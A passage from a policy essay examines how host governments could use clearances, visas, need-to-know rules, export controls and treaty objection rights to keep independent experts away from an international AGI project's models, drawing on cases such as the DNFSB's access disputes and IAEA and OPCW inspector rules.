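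The ILO tribunal had been less deferential in a similar case. In 1980 it ruled for Rosescu, a Romanian employee of the IAEA whose contract the agency had declined to extend properly after Romania objected. The tribunal held that the agency's head had to decide in the agency's own interests and could not simply give way to a member state. Rosescu's position differed somewhat from Yakimetz's, but the two rulings show how much the outcome may depend on an organisation's contract wording and choice of tribunal.

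If a new consortium took Ana on secondment from State A, the state could remove her from the board just by calling her back to her old job, without accusing her of anything. The consortium would still be tempted by secondment, because governments and their AI safety institutes employ some of the people it would want and would rather lend them than lose them. It could instead hire Ana directly and ask State A only to promise that she could return to her job afterwards. She would still not be fully independent, because she would want State A to keep that promise.

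### Experts who cannot leave

A government can also prevent its expert from reaching the organisation. Dumitru Mazilu, a Romanian, was writing a report on human rights and young people for a UN body of independent experts. From 1987 Romania stopped him from travelling to Geneva and said that he was too ill to work, which he denied in messages to the UN. The UN asked the International Court of Justice for an opinion, and on 15 December 1989 the Court held unanimously that an expert on a UN mission has legal protection for his work even against his own state and while he is at home.

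A week later, revolution overthrew the Romanian government, so nobody found out whether it would have complied. By then it had ignored the UN for more than two years. Mazilu still got a report out of the country. An expert on an AI board might be able to send written opinions in the same way, but she couldn't examine a model while under police surveillance at home.

A government can also end the term of a national who heads an international organisation. Meng Hongwei, the Chinese president of the police organisation Interpol, flew home from France in September 2018 and disappeared. China then announced that it was investigating him, and Interpol received his resignation. A Chinese court later sentenced him to 13 and a half years in prison for bribery. The charges may have been true, and Meng was also a Chinese deputy minister, so he had never been independent in the way an expert member should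 be. But Interpol's members had elected him, and China ended his term without consulting them.

China has reportedly begun to restrict travel by AI researchers. In February 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid the United States. The Journal said officials feared that the travellers might reveal secrets or be detained by the Americans as bargaining chips. Those who went anyway had to report their plans beforehand and describe their meetings afterwards. In March the Information, a technology news site, reported that some employees of the AI company DeepSeek could not travel freely because the company's owners had taken their passports.

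These accounts come from unnamed sources, and the first describes an instruction rather than a legal ban. They don't show what China would do with a scientist it had agreed to put on an international board. But a state that treats its best researchers as people who know secrets has an obvious reason to keep them at home, and a board would most want those same researchers. The rule about reporting meetings could harm even an expert who travels freely, because her colleagues might stop speaking openly in front of her.

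Democracies have similar powers, though they probably use them less. In 1981 the US Supreme Court upheld the government's decision to revoke the passport of Philip Agee, a former CIA officer who was travelling around the world exposing the agency's agents. An American expert who threatened to reveal what she had seen in a data centre could also have her passport revoked.

A consortium has few good defences against a home state. It could let experts live near its offices for their whole term, which would have helped Mazilu but not Meng. Or it could avoid relying on one country for any essential skill, and keep a trained substitute from another country. Neither measure would protect an expert whose family still lives in the home state.

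### Money instead of the job

International tribunals gave many of these employees a fair hearing, which the loyalty board and the Senate subcommittee arguably had not. The tribunals also established that an organisation must pay compensation when it unlawfully gives in to political pressure, but they rarely got anyone back into a disputed post.

In April 2002, after a campaign led by the United States, the members of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons voted to remove its first head, José Bustani, in the middle of his term. The vote was 48 to seven, with 43 abstentions. In 2003, when his successor had been in office for a year, the International Labour Organization's tribunal ruled that the dismissal was unlawful, because international civil servants would have little independence if members could end their terms at will. It awarded Bustani his salary for the rest of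 his term and €50,000 in moral damages.

Compensation is a reasonable remedy for a translator, who has lost mainly her income and career, but it does much less for a safety board that has lost its only specialist in deceptive models. A government that wanted Ana gone before a vote would probably consider two years of her salary a low price, especially since the tribunals' awards come out of the organisation's budget, to which every member contributes.

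The statutes of the two main tribunal systems differ on who chooses between reinstatement and compensation. When a UN tribunal cancels a dismissal today, it must also set a sum that the organisation can pay instead of reinstating the person, normally no more than two years' salary. The ILO tribunal decides for itself whether reinstatement is possible and advisable. A consortium that wanted to protect its experts would do better with the ILO's rule, and better still with a power to keep an expert in her post while the tribunal considers her case. Yakimetz's contract ended six months before the tribunal ruled, and he waited another three years for the International Court of Justice to give its opinion.

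The consortium would also have to give its experts the right to bring cases to a tribunal. The UN's tribunals hear cases from staff but generally not from outside experts on short missions. If the consortium appointed Ana as a part-time adviser to keep her independent, she might have less protection than its staff translators.

Even the best tribunal would have jurisdiction only over the consortium. It could order the consortium to restore Ana's contract, salary and vote, but it could not make State B admit her or State A return her passport. Reinstatement would help if the consortium had dismissed her to please a government, but if a government had simply kept her out, she would return to the board still unable to enter its data centre.

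## Cleared board members who are kept from sites and documents

Officials can still refuse files to an expert whose clearance, visa and contract are all in order. This has happened twice in the past decade to the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (DNFSB), an independent body of experts that reviews safety at American nuclear weapons sites. One published AGI proposal takes the DNFSB as a partial model. The Energy Department owns the sites and controls most of what the DNFSB needs to see.

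### What the DNFSB can do

Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (DNFSB) in 1988. Its five members must be US citizens and respected experts in nuclear safety, according to the DNFSB. The president nominates them, the Senate confirms them, and no more than three may belong to the same political party.

In 2019 the DNFSB had about 90 staff, most of them in its technical office, according to GAO's *Nuclear Safety* (2020). The staff oversee more than 150 facilities at ten sites, where contractors handle plutonium, radioactive waste and nuclear weapons. A few, called resident inspectors, are based at the sites and report weekly on what they see.

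The DNFSB can't set rules, order changes or fine anyone. It can send the Secretary of Energy a formal recommendation, which he may reject, but he has to reply in writing and publish his reasons. It can also legally require him to report to it on a safety problem.

A regulator that was denied files could threaten to close the plant. The DNFSB can only persuade, so it depends more on knowing what is happening.

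### What Order 140.1 restricted

For years the department dealt with the DNFSB under a manual whose first version the two had worked out together in 1996. On 14 May 2018 the department replaced the manual with Order 140.1, having shown the DNFSB a draft only 18 days earlier. The order restricted access in several ways:

- It exempted facilities in the lower hazard categories, where an accident would do serious harm only nearby, if at all.
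- It defined the "public" whose safety the DNFSB looks after as people outside the site boundary. This left out the workers, who would probably be the first to suffer in an accident.
- It let the department withhold drafts and other material from before a final decision, and keep DNFSB staff out of meetings where officials were still deliberating.
- It required extra approvals inside the department before information could go to the DNFSB. Contractors run the sites, and the DNFSB reported cases in which they or government staff used the order to delay answers to resident inspectors.

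The law entitled the DNFSB to whatever access it "considers necessary", and the order's most important change was to leave those words out. GAO concluded that this let the department, rather than the DNFSB, decide what the DNFSB needed.

DNFSB staff soon lost access to meetings at Pantex, the Texas plant where workers assemble and dismantle nuclear weapons. Specialists there evaluate the procedures, equipment and people involved and look for gaps in safety. They hear briefings, watch demonstrations, deliberate and then write a report. DNFSB staff had observed the deliberations since at least 1993. In May 2018 a senior official from the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which runs the department's weapons programme, told them that they could no longer attend certain meetings because these were deliberative.

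The stated reason had nothing to do with anyone's clearance. The staff could presumably read the final reports, but those may leave out a doubt that one specialist raised and the others talked him out of. Ana would have the same problem if she could read a safety case but not hear the engineers argue about it.

The department did have a reasonable complaint, because its old manual let the DNFSB accept or reject the department's plans for carrying out the board's recommendations, a power the law never gave the board. In 2017 the directors of the national laboratories complained that the DNFSB had become the de facto regulator of all the department's operations, even those unrelated to national security. Dan Brouillette, the deputy secretary, told a hearing that the manual had blurred the line between outside advisers and the department, which owns and regulates the sites. Rick Perry, the Secretary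 of Energy, insisted that the order didn't stop the DNFSB from doing its job.

The DNFSB's chairman wrote to Perry in September 2018 that the order "wrongly attempts to diminish" the board's ability to carry out its legal duties. The following April he told Congress that the members unanimously thought the order conflicted with a plain reading of the law.

GAO largely agreed with the DNFSB. In October 2020 it reported that several parts of the order conflicted with the law in force when the department issued it, and that the department had given no reasoned explanation for abandoning long-standing practices. The department replied that GAO had shown no basis for these findings. But the only legal analysis the department had given GAO was a draft opinion on whether "public" includes workers, which did not address the restrictions on access.

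### What Congress changed and what it left

By then Congress had already rewritten the DNFSB's powers in the annual defence act of December 2019, 19 months after the order. DNFSB's *The National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2020* (2020) sets out the changes. The act replaced the DNFSB's right to "ready access" with a right to "prompt and unfettered access", whatever a facility's hazard category. It confirmed that the DNFSB's mission covers workers. It also forbade the DNFSB to publish deliberative information, which implies that the DNFSB is entitled to receive it. The department replaced Order 140.1 in June 2020.

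But Congress kept two exceptions. The current text, as published by FindLaw, lets the Secretary deny information "only to any person who" either lacks an appropriate clearance or doesn't need the information for that person's duties.

The DNFSB told its staff in March 2020 that the Secretary could use these exceptions only against individuals, not to refuse a request from the DNFSB as a whole. This reading fits the wording, but it would do little to protect an expert board. If Ana is the only member who understands deceptive models, a host that denies her access to the weights has in practice denied it to the whole board.

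The first exception also gives the department power over its own overseers, because the Secretary of Energy grants the clearances. American rules give a person who loses a clearance some right, at least in principle, to written reasons and an appeal.

The second exception, need-to-know, is easier to misuse because an official can decide it separately for each document, and a person who is refused normally gets none of those protections. The law lets the DNFSB decide what access the board needs, but it lets the Secretary decide what each person needs. Since someone has to read each file for the board, the Secretary can still limit the board's access by refusing individuals. President Obama's 2009 Executive Order 13526 defines need-to-know for U.S. classified information as a determination made within the executive branch. Under that definition, neither Ana nor her chair could decide that she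 needs to see a document.

A consortium could settle most of this beforehand by writing the experts' duties into its treaty. If the treaty made examining the weights part of every expert's job, the host would find it hard to argue that Ana didn't need to see them. People would still argue about documents nobody had thought of, and the treaty would have to specify who settles those disputes.

DNFSB officials told GAO that the department might interpret the exceptions broadly to withhold information that the DNFSB had always received. GAO recommended that the department and the DNFSB agree in writing on what the exceptions meant, and the two signed a memorandum of understanding in February 2022.

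The same defence act also made it harder to keep the DNFSB's seats filled. GAO's *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* notes that the act stopped most members from serving past the end of their terms.

### One member and a new round of refusals

The DNFSB needs three members for a quorum. It lost its quorum in January 2025, when Joyce Connery retired, according to its inspector general (DNFSB OIG, 2025). Thomas Summers completed his second term on 18 October 2025, which left only Patricia Lee, whose term ends in October 2027 (Nuclear News, *DNFSB’s Summers ends board tenure, extending agency’s loss of quorum*, 2025). Lee was still the only member in July 2026, according to Exchange Monitor's *DOE still restricting access to federal nuclear defense safety watchdog*.

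The Spokesman-Review, citing GAO, warned that the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (DNFSB) would lose its power to issue formal recommendations after a year without a quorum. That year ended in January 2026. The board's staff can still inspect sites and give advice, but the Secretary of Energy no longer has to explain publicly why he rejects that advice.

Some officials also used the empty seats as an excuse to withhold information. In a letter to the Secretary on 29 April, the DNFSB (2026) complained that these officials said they had not answered certain requests because the board had no quorum. Lee replied that the department's duty to cooperate doesn't depend on how many members the board has.

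On 10 March 2026 two senior officials sent the department's field offices new instructions for dealing with the DNFSB. Staff who believed that a request might exceed the DNFSB's legal authority had to withhold the information and refer the request to headquarters and the lawyers. The officials also told staff not to share draft safety standards. These instructions revived two of the main disputes over Order 140.1, although Congress had since rewritten the law.

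The DNFSB (2026) told Congress in July that its access problems were the most significant in its history. In the first half of the year the department had explicitly refused eight requests. Four of them show the kinds of reason it gave:

| What the DNFSB asked for | Why the NNSA refused |
|---|---|
| To listen to a regular call about safety and operations across the weapons sites | The call was only for the NNSA's own staff and contractors |
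| A weekly report from the Y-12 weapons plant in Tennessee | It contained deliberative or predecisional information |
| Technical reviews supporting two permanent exemptions from safety rules at Pantex | They were strictly for internal purposes |
| A schedule of subcritical experiments, which stop short of a nuclear chain reaction | It went beyond the DNFSB's mission |

The law allows refusals only because of a particular person's clearance or need-to-know. By the DNFSB's account, none of the eight refusals was made on those grounds. The refusal of the schedule comes closest, but the NNSA applied something like need-to-know to a whole agency.

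The department's case has some merit. The law excludes the safety of atomic weapons from the DNFSB's functions, and the sites have many buildings that are not defence nuclear facilities. According to the March instructions, field offices had complained that DNFSB staff sought more than the law allowed. Officials may also speak more freely about a draft when no outside reviewer is listening.

But the instructions left out part of the provision that excludes weapon safety. The missing sentence gives the DNFSB any information on atomic weapons that it needs for its own work. The DNFSB also can't check whether the department has correctly judged what falls outside the board's remit. The NNSA now blacks out parts of its reports from the Nevada test site on the ground that they don't concern defence nuclear facilities, and DNFSB staff may never find out if it blacks out something relevant.

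This can stall safety reviews, as it did at Pantex. DNFSB staff wanted to examine the electrical testers that workers use on nuclear explosives, because a stray current could be very dangerous. They asked for 33 documents and held two sets of discussions with the NNSA and its contractors in January and February. On 11 March, the day after the date on the new instructions, the NNSA paused its cooperation while it considered whether the review was within the DNFSB's jurisdiction. It had not announced a decision by July. There is no evidence that the testers are unsafe, but the DNFSB could not finish its review.

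The department has also left many requests unanswered. Every six months the DNFSB must list for Congress the written requests that the Secretary has denied. In January the DNFSB (2026) reported delays but no formal denials, so a department could have avoided any recorded denials by never replying. In July it listed 17 overdue items as "constructive denials", treating the long silence as a refusal. A consortium could automatically count any request as refused if it is still unanswered after, say, 30 days.

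*Here's why a top safety watchdog can't get full access* (Neugeboren, 2026) reported that the DNFSB still lacked full access to the Nevada site in late November. The board's main remedy is to complain to Congress, which took 19 months to change the law the first time, and the department now reads the new law narrowly. An AGI consortium could give its experts more leverage by barring a training run until they confirm they have the files they need. It would also need someone to reject unreasonable requests, because otherwise an expert who opposed a run could block it just by asking for more files.

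### Foreign experts and export rules

Ana could have trouble with the American rule on deemed exports even if every official agreed that she needed the files.

Whether Ana needs a licence depends on the technology and her nationality. If the company could send the technology to State A without a licence, it can also show it to her, but a colleague from a less trusted country might need a licence to see the same file. A US permanent resident doesn't count as a foreigner under this rule. The State Department's separate rules for military technology are stricter and cover every citizenship a person has ever held, not just the most recent.

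An export in this sense happens only if the foreigner learns something about the technology. Ana could probably walk past racks of servers without anyone needing a licence. Examining a model's weights or training code is much more likely to count as an export, and so is a detailed conversation with the engineers who wrote the code.

The company that holds the technology has to apply for the licence, so Ana could not. The Commerce Department consults other departments and can attach conditions, such as limits on what she may see. Congress has exempted most of these decisions from the ordinary court review of government agencies' decisions. A refusal would therefore have nearly all the features of an access veto, even if no official objected to Ana personally.

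The rules could also interfere with the board's discussions. If Ana explained controlled details to a colleague from State C, that might count as another export, to State C. Experts of five nationalities might need several permissions before they could discuss one result. If the host were the United States, the consortium would do best to negotiate a single authorisation for all its experts before building the data centre.

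American policy on model weights has changed quickly. In January 2025 the Biden administration announced export controls on the weights of the most advanced closed models, and in May the Trump administration dropped them before companies had to comply. The June 2026 order against Anthropic covered all foreigners, so it went further than the ordinary deemed export rule, which distinguishes between countries.

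The order's effect on safety work is unclear. There seems to be no public account of which tasks Anthropic's foreign employees had to stop, or of any outside evaluator who lost access because of nationality. Anthropic had to switch the models off for everyone, so even an American testing them through the public service would have had to stop.

A consortium's data centre might be able to check nationalities and so apply a similar order exactly as written. On a board of five with one expert from the host state, the other four would lose access on the same day, and only the host's expert could still examine the model.

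## What published plans for AGI projects say about clearance and access

An expert's access is easiest to protect in a project's founding documents, before any government has a reason to want her excluded. Several groups have published plans for AGI projects. How well each plan would protect an expert depends on who appoints the experts, whether their decisions bind the project, what access they get, and who clears them.

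Two of the plans describe their expert boards in some detail. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, by Sarah Hastings-Woodhouse, is about a project that the US government would run alone. *Building CERN for AI*, which Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues (2025) wrote for the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, proposes a European public lab for general-purpose AI. The lab would cost €30–35 billion over its first three years.

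Two other plans give experts or inspectors a narrower job. The philosopher William MacAskill's plan for Forethought borrows its structure from Intelsat, an intergovernmental organisation that ran communications satellites. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty intended to stop the race to superhuman AI. The treaty would still allow some training runs, but inspectors would have to approve the larger ones.

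All four plans are clearer about what these people may decide than about who would clear them:

| Plan | Who appoints them | Do their decisions bind? | Access | Who clears them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* | The president, with the Senate's consent | Yes | The same as on-site contractors | Not stated |
| Petropoulos and colleagues | A board of member countries' representatives | No | Enough "visibility" to give useful advice | Not stated in the governance chapter |
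| Forethought | Not stated in the main text | Yes, on whether AGI has arrived | Not stated in the main text | Not stated in the main text |
| Scher and colleagues | Inspectors represent the United States and China | Yes, on medium-sized training runs | Training code and data, under supervision | Not stated in the article on training runs |

### A binding board inside the US government

Under Hastings-Woodhouse's proposal, engineers would have to present a safety case to a board at several points, including before training, before staff start using a new model, and before the model gets access to more systems. At each point the project could continue only if a supermajority of the board agreed. Congress would give the board this authority by law.

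She wants the experts to be full members because the four physicists who advised the president's committee on nuclear energy in 1945 were not members, and their advice was not binding. Full membership would be an improvement, but it would not have stopped one of the four, Robert Oppenheimer, from losing his security clearance in 1954.

Board members would have the same access to data centres, information and staff as contractors who work on site. Like contractors at secret American sites, they would presumably need a clearance and a need-to-know, which would limit this access. Hastings-Woodhouse mentions clearances only when she suggests that a separate team working on treaty verification could have less stringent ones than people inside the core project. Board members who examine the project's models would probably need the stricter kind.

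She suggests copying the appointment process of two nuclear bodies, the DNFSB and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses civilian reactors. The National Academy of Sciences keeps a list of qualified people to help the president choose DNFSB members. If Congress also copied the DNFSB's citizenship rule, Ana could not serve. The rule would be reasonable for a national project, but a consortium could hardly adopt it.

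The first three of the four premises of an access veto hold here. An expert could hardly judge a safety case without examining the model, and she would have to do that at the data centre, because Hastings-Woodhouse wants the training computers to have no connection to outside networks. The US government would control both the site and the clearances. After *Egan* and *Lee*, American courts are unlikely to overturn a refusal unless Congress tells them how to review one. Congress could do so in the law it would have to pass to create the board.

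The plan has a better answer to the fourth premise, that a member without access can't do her job. The engineers have to prove that the model is safe, so an expert who hasn't seen the evidence can vote no. A government that wanted the run to go ahead would have a reason to show her the files.

It would also have a reason to remove her from the board, though whether that changes the outcome depends on the exact voting rule. Hastings-Woodhouse doesn't define a supermajority, so suppose it is two-thirds of a board of five. If three members favour a run and two oppose it, the run has only 60% support and is blocked. Now suppose one of the opponents loses her clearance and therefore her seat. If the rule counts only sitting members, three out of four is 75% and the run goes ahead. If it counts all five seats, the run still needs four votes and remains blocked.

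The president could also nominate a milder replacement, and the pool of equally qualified people may be small. Hastings-Woodhouse wants members who understand how AI could cause a catastrophe, and she cites a survey of 111 AI experts, most of whom had not heard of basic concepts in that field. She would recruit partly from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body. Its staff would know the subject, but some might hope to return to their old jobs, which would give the government another way to pressure them.

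A member without a clearance might also not be told about emergencies. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes a fast channel for reporting dangerous capabilities to the board and to senior officials, modeled on the system that carries urgent intelligence to the president. She suggests that the National Security Agency could run it. If the messages were classified, an uncleared member would presumably not receive them, despite soon having to vote on what to do.

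### A European lab with two expert boards

Petropoulos and colleagues would have political representatives of the member countries make their lab's main strategic decisions, with votes partly weighted by how much each country has invested. Two boards of independent experts would report to these representatives. The Mission Alignment Board would audit the lab and publish some of its findings. The Scaling and Deployment Board would advise on which models to scale up or release, and check whether the lab was following its own safety rules.

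Neither expert board could stop a training run. The political representatives would choose the first members of both boards. After that, members of the Mission Alignment Board would propose their own successors, but the representatives could still reject them.

The plan's reasons for putting politicians on the top board are that AI is already political and that a board that only looked neutral would invite "backdoor influence". Governments could gain that kind of influence over the expert boards by controlling access. A government would need support from other members to keep a critic off an expert board openly, but it might need only its own security service to keep her from seeing the files.

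Whether one government could do this depends on how secret the work is. The lab's leaders would place each research programme in a lower or upper security tier. Universities and companies across Europe could join in most lower-tier work, while in-house teams would do nearly all the upper-tier work at a central facility. Partners would get access according to their "trust level and security clearance". The governance chapter doesn't settle whether this test would also apply to members of the expert boards.

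A veto over access would be weak in the lower tier, because an expert could do much of her job without seeing anything secret. It would be more of a problem in the upper tier, because one country would host the lab's most sensitive work. That country's border would probably be a smaller obstacle than America's, at least for the many experts who would be EU citizens and could normally enter and work there freely. But the plan would also make Britain and Canada founding members, and their citizens don't have that right.

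Clearance is the bigger uncertainty because the governance chapter does not specify who would issue clearances or hear appeals. If the host did both alone, it could refuse an expert clearance without any outside review. She could still advise on everything else, but she could not examine the upper-tier models, which would most need a second opinion.

Experts might also come to need a clearance after joining the board. The Mission Alignment Board would write a plan for changing how the lab is run as AI becomes more capable. Petropoulos and colleagues expect that extreme capabilities might require "wide security clearances, increased vetting or more centralisation" and that the lab would probably have to make such changes under great pressure.

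If the experts had joined without clearances, they might then all need them at once. If vetting took as long as it does for Top Secret work at American defence contractors, both boards could be unable to examine the lab's most dangerous models for eight months. A government that disliked one expert could let her fail the new vetting without proposing to remove her. The lab could avoid much of this by vetting experts on appointment for the highest clearance they might later need. The Mission Alignment Board would be well placed to write that into its plan, although the political representatives and the lab's director would have to approve it.

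An expert might also lose access because of something her government did. Under the plan by Petropoulos and colleagues, countries with partial membership could take part only in less sensitive work, and a full member that broke the rules could lose access to sensitive technology. These limits apply to countries, and it is unclear what would happen to an expert who was a national of a restricted country. Petropoulos and colleagues oppose nationality rules for the lab's staff. EuroHPC, the EU's supercomputing body, adopted such rules, but they argue that the rules would do their lab too much harm. The same argument would apply at least as strongly to the lab's expert boards, since it would need only a few people for them and would want the best.

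### Plans with a smaller role for experts

In MacAskill's plan, the expert committee's ruling on whether AGI has arrived could have large consequences, because the treaty is interim and its members would have to replace it within five years of AGI's arrival or by 2045, whichever came first.

The United States would have 52% of the votes, and most decisions would need only a simple majority. MacAskill lists the major decisions that would need two-thirds, such as releasing a model's weights or choosing the company that builds it, but appointing the expert committee is not among them. If a simple majority were enough to appoint it, the United States could alone choose the people who decide when its majority comes up for renegotiation.

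MacAskill is much more careful about who controls the models. Half of the project's computing power would be outside the United States. If technically feasible, the project would encrypt the weights and give each founding member a part, and two-thirds of those members would have to agree to unlock the weights. He suggests nine founding members, so six would have to agree, and no single government could unlock the weights alone or stop the others from doing so.

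If the United States refused to admit an expert, she might still be able to work at a data centre in Canada or Japan, which weakens the premise that one state controls the access she needs. But the main text doesn't cover visas or clearances for experts. Five of the nine countries, including the United States and Britain, are included partly because they already share sensitive information with one another. Nationals of the other four, Germany, Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands, might find it harder to get clearance.

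Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute would ban any training run that uses more than 10^24 calculations. Under optimistic assumptions, 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips could do that many in about two years. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need written approval from inspectors representing the United States and China, who would have to be on site.

These inspectors are closer to state delegates than to expert members. If France turned away a Chinese inspector, China could send another, and France would have a good reason to admit the replacement, because its training run could not start otherwise. A new technical body would also review the training code and data, and could refuse to permit a run if its staff did not get enough access. The drawback is that either the United States or China could stop a run in any member country by withholding its approval, for good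 reasons or bad ones.

Under the draft, inspectors should also be able to reach any large cluster of AI chips within 12 hours from an international airport, but this helps only if the host country lets them in.

The head of the technical body would have less protection than the inspectors' work. An Executive Council, at first just the United States and China, would appoint the head for four years, with a possible second term. The council acts by consensus, so either country alone could block the second term, much as the United States blocked Seung Wha Chang's at the WTO.

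*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) includes no expert board and no rule on clearances. It proposes a partnership of countries that have strong AI researchers but can't on their own keep up with the United States and China. The member states would oversee the project's leaders, who would otherwise run it with considerable freedom.

The partnership would need a clearance rule fairly soon, because its recruitment plan depends on people with international careers. Abecassis and colleagues calculate that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from, or work in, countries other than the United States and China, and they hope to "call home" many of those who have left. Someone who has spent ten years in California or Beijing might be the person the partnership wants, but might also be hard to vet. The members would have to agree on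 whose security service does the vetting and whether the others must accept the result.

The 2023 MAGIC proposal describes broad goals more than detailed rules. It calls for a highly secure institution with the collective support of its member states, a combination that probably makes clearances hardest to agree on. *Towards a Global Agency for Governing Artificial General Intelligence* proposes an even broader set of sponsors, with the UN and the engineering association IEEE alongside governments and companies.

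AGI might also come from companies rather than from a treaty organisation. One option is to let investors and governments around the world buy shares in those companies, so that many countries have a say and a stake in the profits. The host government would still regulate the companies and could insist on vetting their technical staff to prevent espionage. Foreign shareholders could help elect an independent expert as a director, but only the host government could give her a security clearance. If a company did classified work in the United States, existing rules on foreign ownership might also require the government to approve some directors.

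### The case for settling clearance later

It would be unreasonable to demand complete visa rules from outlines of an institution that nobody has agreed to build. MacAskill expects his specifics to be wrong, and published them to give people something concrete to criticise. Abecassis and colleagues deliberately leave choices to the founding members.

They could also say that strict security is a safety measure. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a finding by the research organisation RAND that, without government help, AI companies may be unable to stop determined states from stealing model weights. Nobody can take the weights back once they are stolen, and the thief could use them without any expert board's approval. On this view, wrongly refusing a good expert does less harm than wrongly admitting a spy.

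That may well be right for the weights. It is a weaker argument for keeping an expert away from a summary of test results or a meeting where engineers discuss their doubts, because a leak from either would usually do less damage.

If a plan leaves access rules for later, states can gain a veto when the details are settled. Scher and colleagues would put many of their plan's details in annexes, and they cite the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as a precedent. That treaty left the rules for inspections to separate agreements between each country and the IAEA. Those agreements gave states the right to refuse individual inspectors, which Iran later used against some of the agency's best inspectors.

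Governments may also adopt a plan in a hurry. MacAskill wants a good design to be ready in case a sudden political change makes leaders want an international project quickly. Petropoulos and colleagues recommend a particular EU legal form partly because EuroHPC used it and was operating ten months after the proposal. With only ten months, ministers might well leave clearances to the host's existing rules. The other members could try to change those rules later, but the host would already have the data centre.

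MacAskill worries that the United States might seize the project once it had AGI, so his outline divides up the weights and gives every founding member access to a kill switch for the data centres. He could be similarly precise about the experts by adding a sentence on who may refuse one of them and who can overrule the refusal.

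## Rules that limit a state's right to object

Several treaties limit how a state may refuse an inspector. They are strictest about timing and much looser about how many people a state may refuse, or why. Hardly any let anyone else overrule a refusal.

### Approval by silence

Under the standard safeguards agreement, an inspector can't start work until the state accepts him, so a state can keep him out by not answering the letter. The Model Additional Protocol of 1997 reverses this. Its Article 11, which the IAEA's *Guidance for States Implementing Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols* (2016) reprints, works like this:

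1. After the Board of Governors approves an official as an inspector, the Director General notifies the state by registered mail.
2. The state counts as having received the letter seven days after the agency sends it.
3. The state then has three months to reject the official. If it does nothing, he becomes a designated inspector for that state.
4. The state can still have him removed later, at any time and without giving a reason.

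Because of the seven-day rule, a state can't delay the deadline by claiming that the letter never arrived. It has about 98 days in all to answer. The older agreements give it only 30 days, but set no consequence for missing the deadline. A consortium could combine the 30-day deadline with automatic approval.

The agency's staff had originally wanted a tighter rule. Their draft of May 1996, reproduced in *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)* (Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and Houck, 2010), gave states two months. It had neither the seven-day rule nor an article on visas. Representatives of 61 states began reviewing the draft article by article that July, according to the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of the Safeguards System* (1996).

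Approval by silence doesn't seem to have been very controversial. Rosenthal and colleagues give each of the main disputes of 1996 and 1997 its own chapter, and none is about designating inspectors. States may have accepted it because they kept the right to say no.

The negotiators argued much longer about whether the new rules would override the old ones. Germany objected to one wording because it thought this would limit the new visa rule to visits under the Protocol, when the intention was to replace the old rule altogether. Under the final text, the Protocol prevails wherever it conflicts with a state's older agreement. A consortium would have to settle the same question, since a founding treaty that admits Ana won't help her much if State B's immigration law takes priority over it.

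The same negotiators let each state reject any inspector, but they did not let each state block changes to the Protocol's lists of nuclear activities and equipment. Egypt and Syria wanted every change to the lists to require each state's approval. The agency's staff replied that technical agreements increasingly let a central body make such changes. Under the final text, the Board can amend the lists on the advice of experts, and the changes bind every state with a Protocol after four months.

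Article 11 therefore helps only against delay. It would not have protected the inspectors Iran removed in 2023, even if the Protocol had been in force there, because Iran could still have withdrawn its consent.

### Timing rules in the Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which has 193 member states, sets a deadline for objecting to inspectors. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) sends each member a list of proposed inspectors, with their nationalities, ranks, qualifications and experience. The member must acknowledge the list immediately. It then has 30 days to reject people in writing, and anyone it doesn't reject counts as accepted.

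The 30-day period starts only when the state acknowledges the list, so a state could arguably prevent it from starting by breaking its duty to acknowledge the list. The Protocol's seven-day rule would close this small gap.

A member state can also object to an inspector it has already accepted, and doesn't have to say why. But the objection takes effect only 30 days after the OPCW receives it. Once the OPCW has notified a state of an inspection, the state can't ask to have anyone removed from the inspection team.

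These two rules make it much harder for a state to remove an inspector because of what she is about to examine. A state that learns shortly before an inspection that a particular specialist is coming has to let her take part. It can object to her future visits, but she may already have seen what it wanted to hide.

A consortium could copy this by fixing the list of experts from the time a developer submits a safety case until the vote. If State B objected to Ana during that period, the objection would apply only to later cases. B could still retaliate against her after the vote, so the rule protects her judgement in that case better than it protects her career.

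The convention also requires each state to accept enough inspectors for the OPCW to rotate them. If refusals leave too few, or otherwise hamper the OPCW's work, its Director-General must refer the matter to the 41-member Executive Council. The rule doesn't specify what the Council must then do. It could apply to the refusal of a single specialist if nobody else could do her work, whereas the equivalent rule at the IAEA covers only repeated refusals.

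A state can get around the limits on its right to object by refusing a visa. From 2021, Syria refused one to the lead technical expert of an OPCW team that was checking whether it had declared all its chemical weapons. The OPCW would not hold the next round of talks without the full team, and the talks stalled for well over a year. In January 2023, the OPCW sent a smaller team to do limited work.

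The OPCW was right that a state shouldn't pick its own examiners. But while the talks were stalled, the OPCW lost access to the people and places it needed to check, at little loss to Syria. Insisting on a particular expert works much better when the state excluding her needs the visit to happen.

### A closed list of reasons

The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to eliminate a class of missiles, limited the reasons for removing an inspector. Each side gave the other lists of up to 200 inspectors. Some would make short visits, while others would live beside one of the other side's missile plants and watch what left it.

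Each side could reject anyone on the list for the permanent posts within 20 days, without giving a reason. After that, a side could have an inspector removed only if he had broken the inspection rules, had committed a crime on its territory, or had ever received a criminal sentence or been expelled. It could not have him removed because of his nationality or because he was too effective.

The weakness was that the side making the accusation also decided whether it was true. The other side had to remove the inspector from the list at once and bring him home if he was already in the country. The main restraint was probably the threat of retaliation, since Moscow knew that if it invented a charge against an American inspector, Washington could do the same to a Soviet one. A consortium with data centres in two rival states might have some of this restraint, but one with a single host would have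 none.

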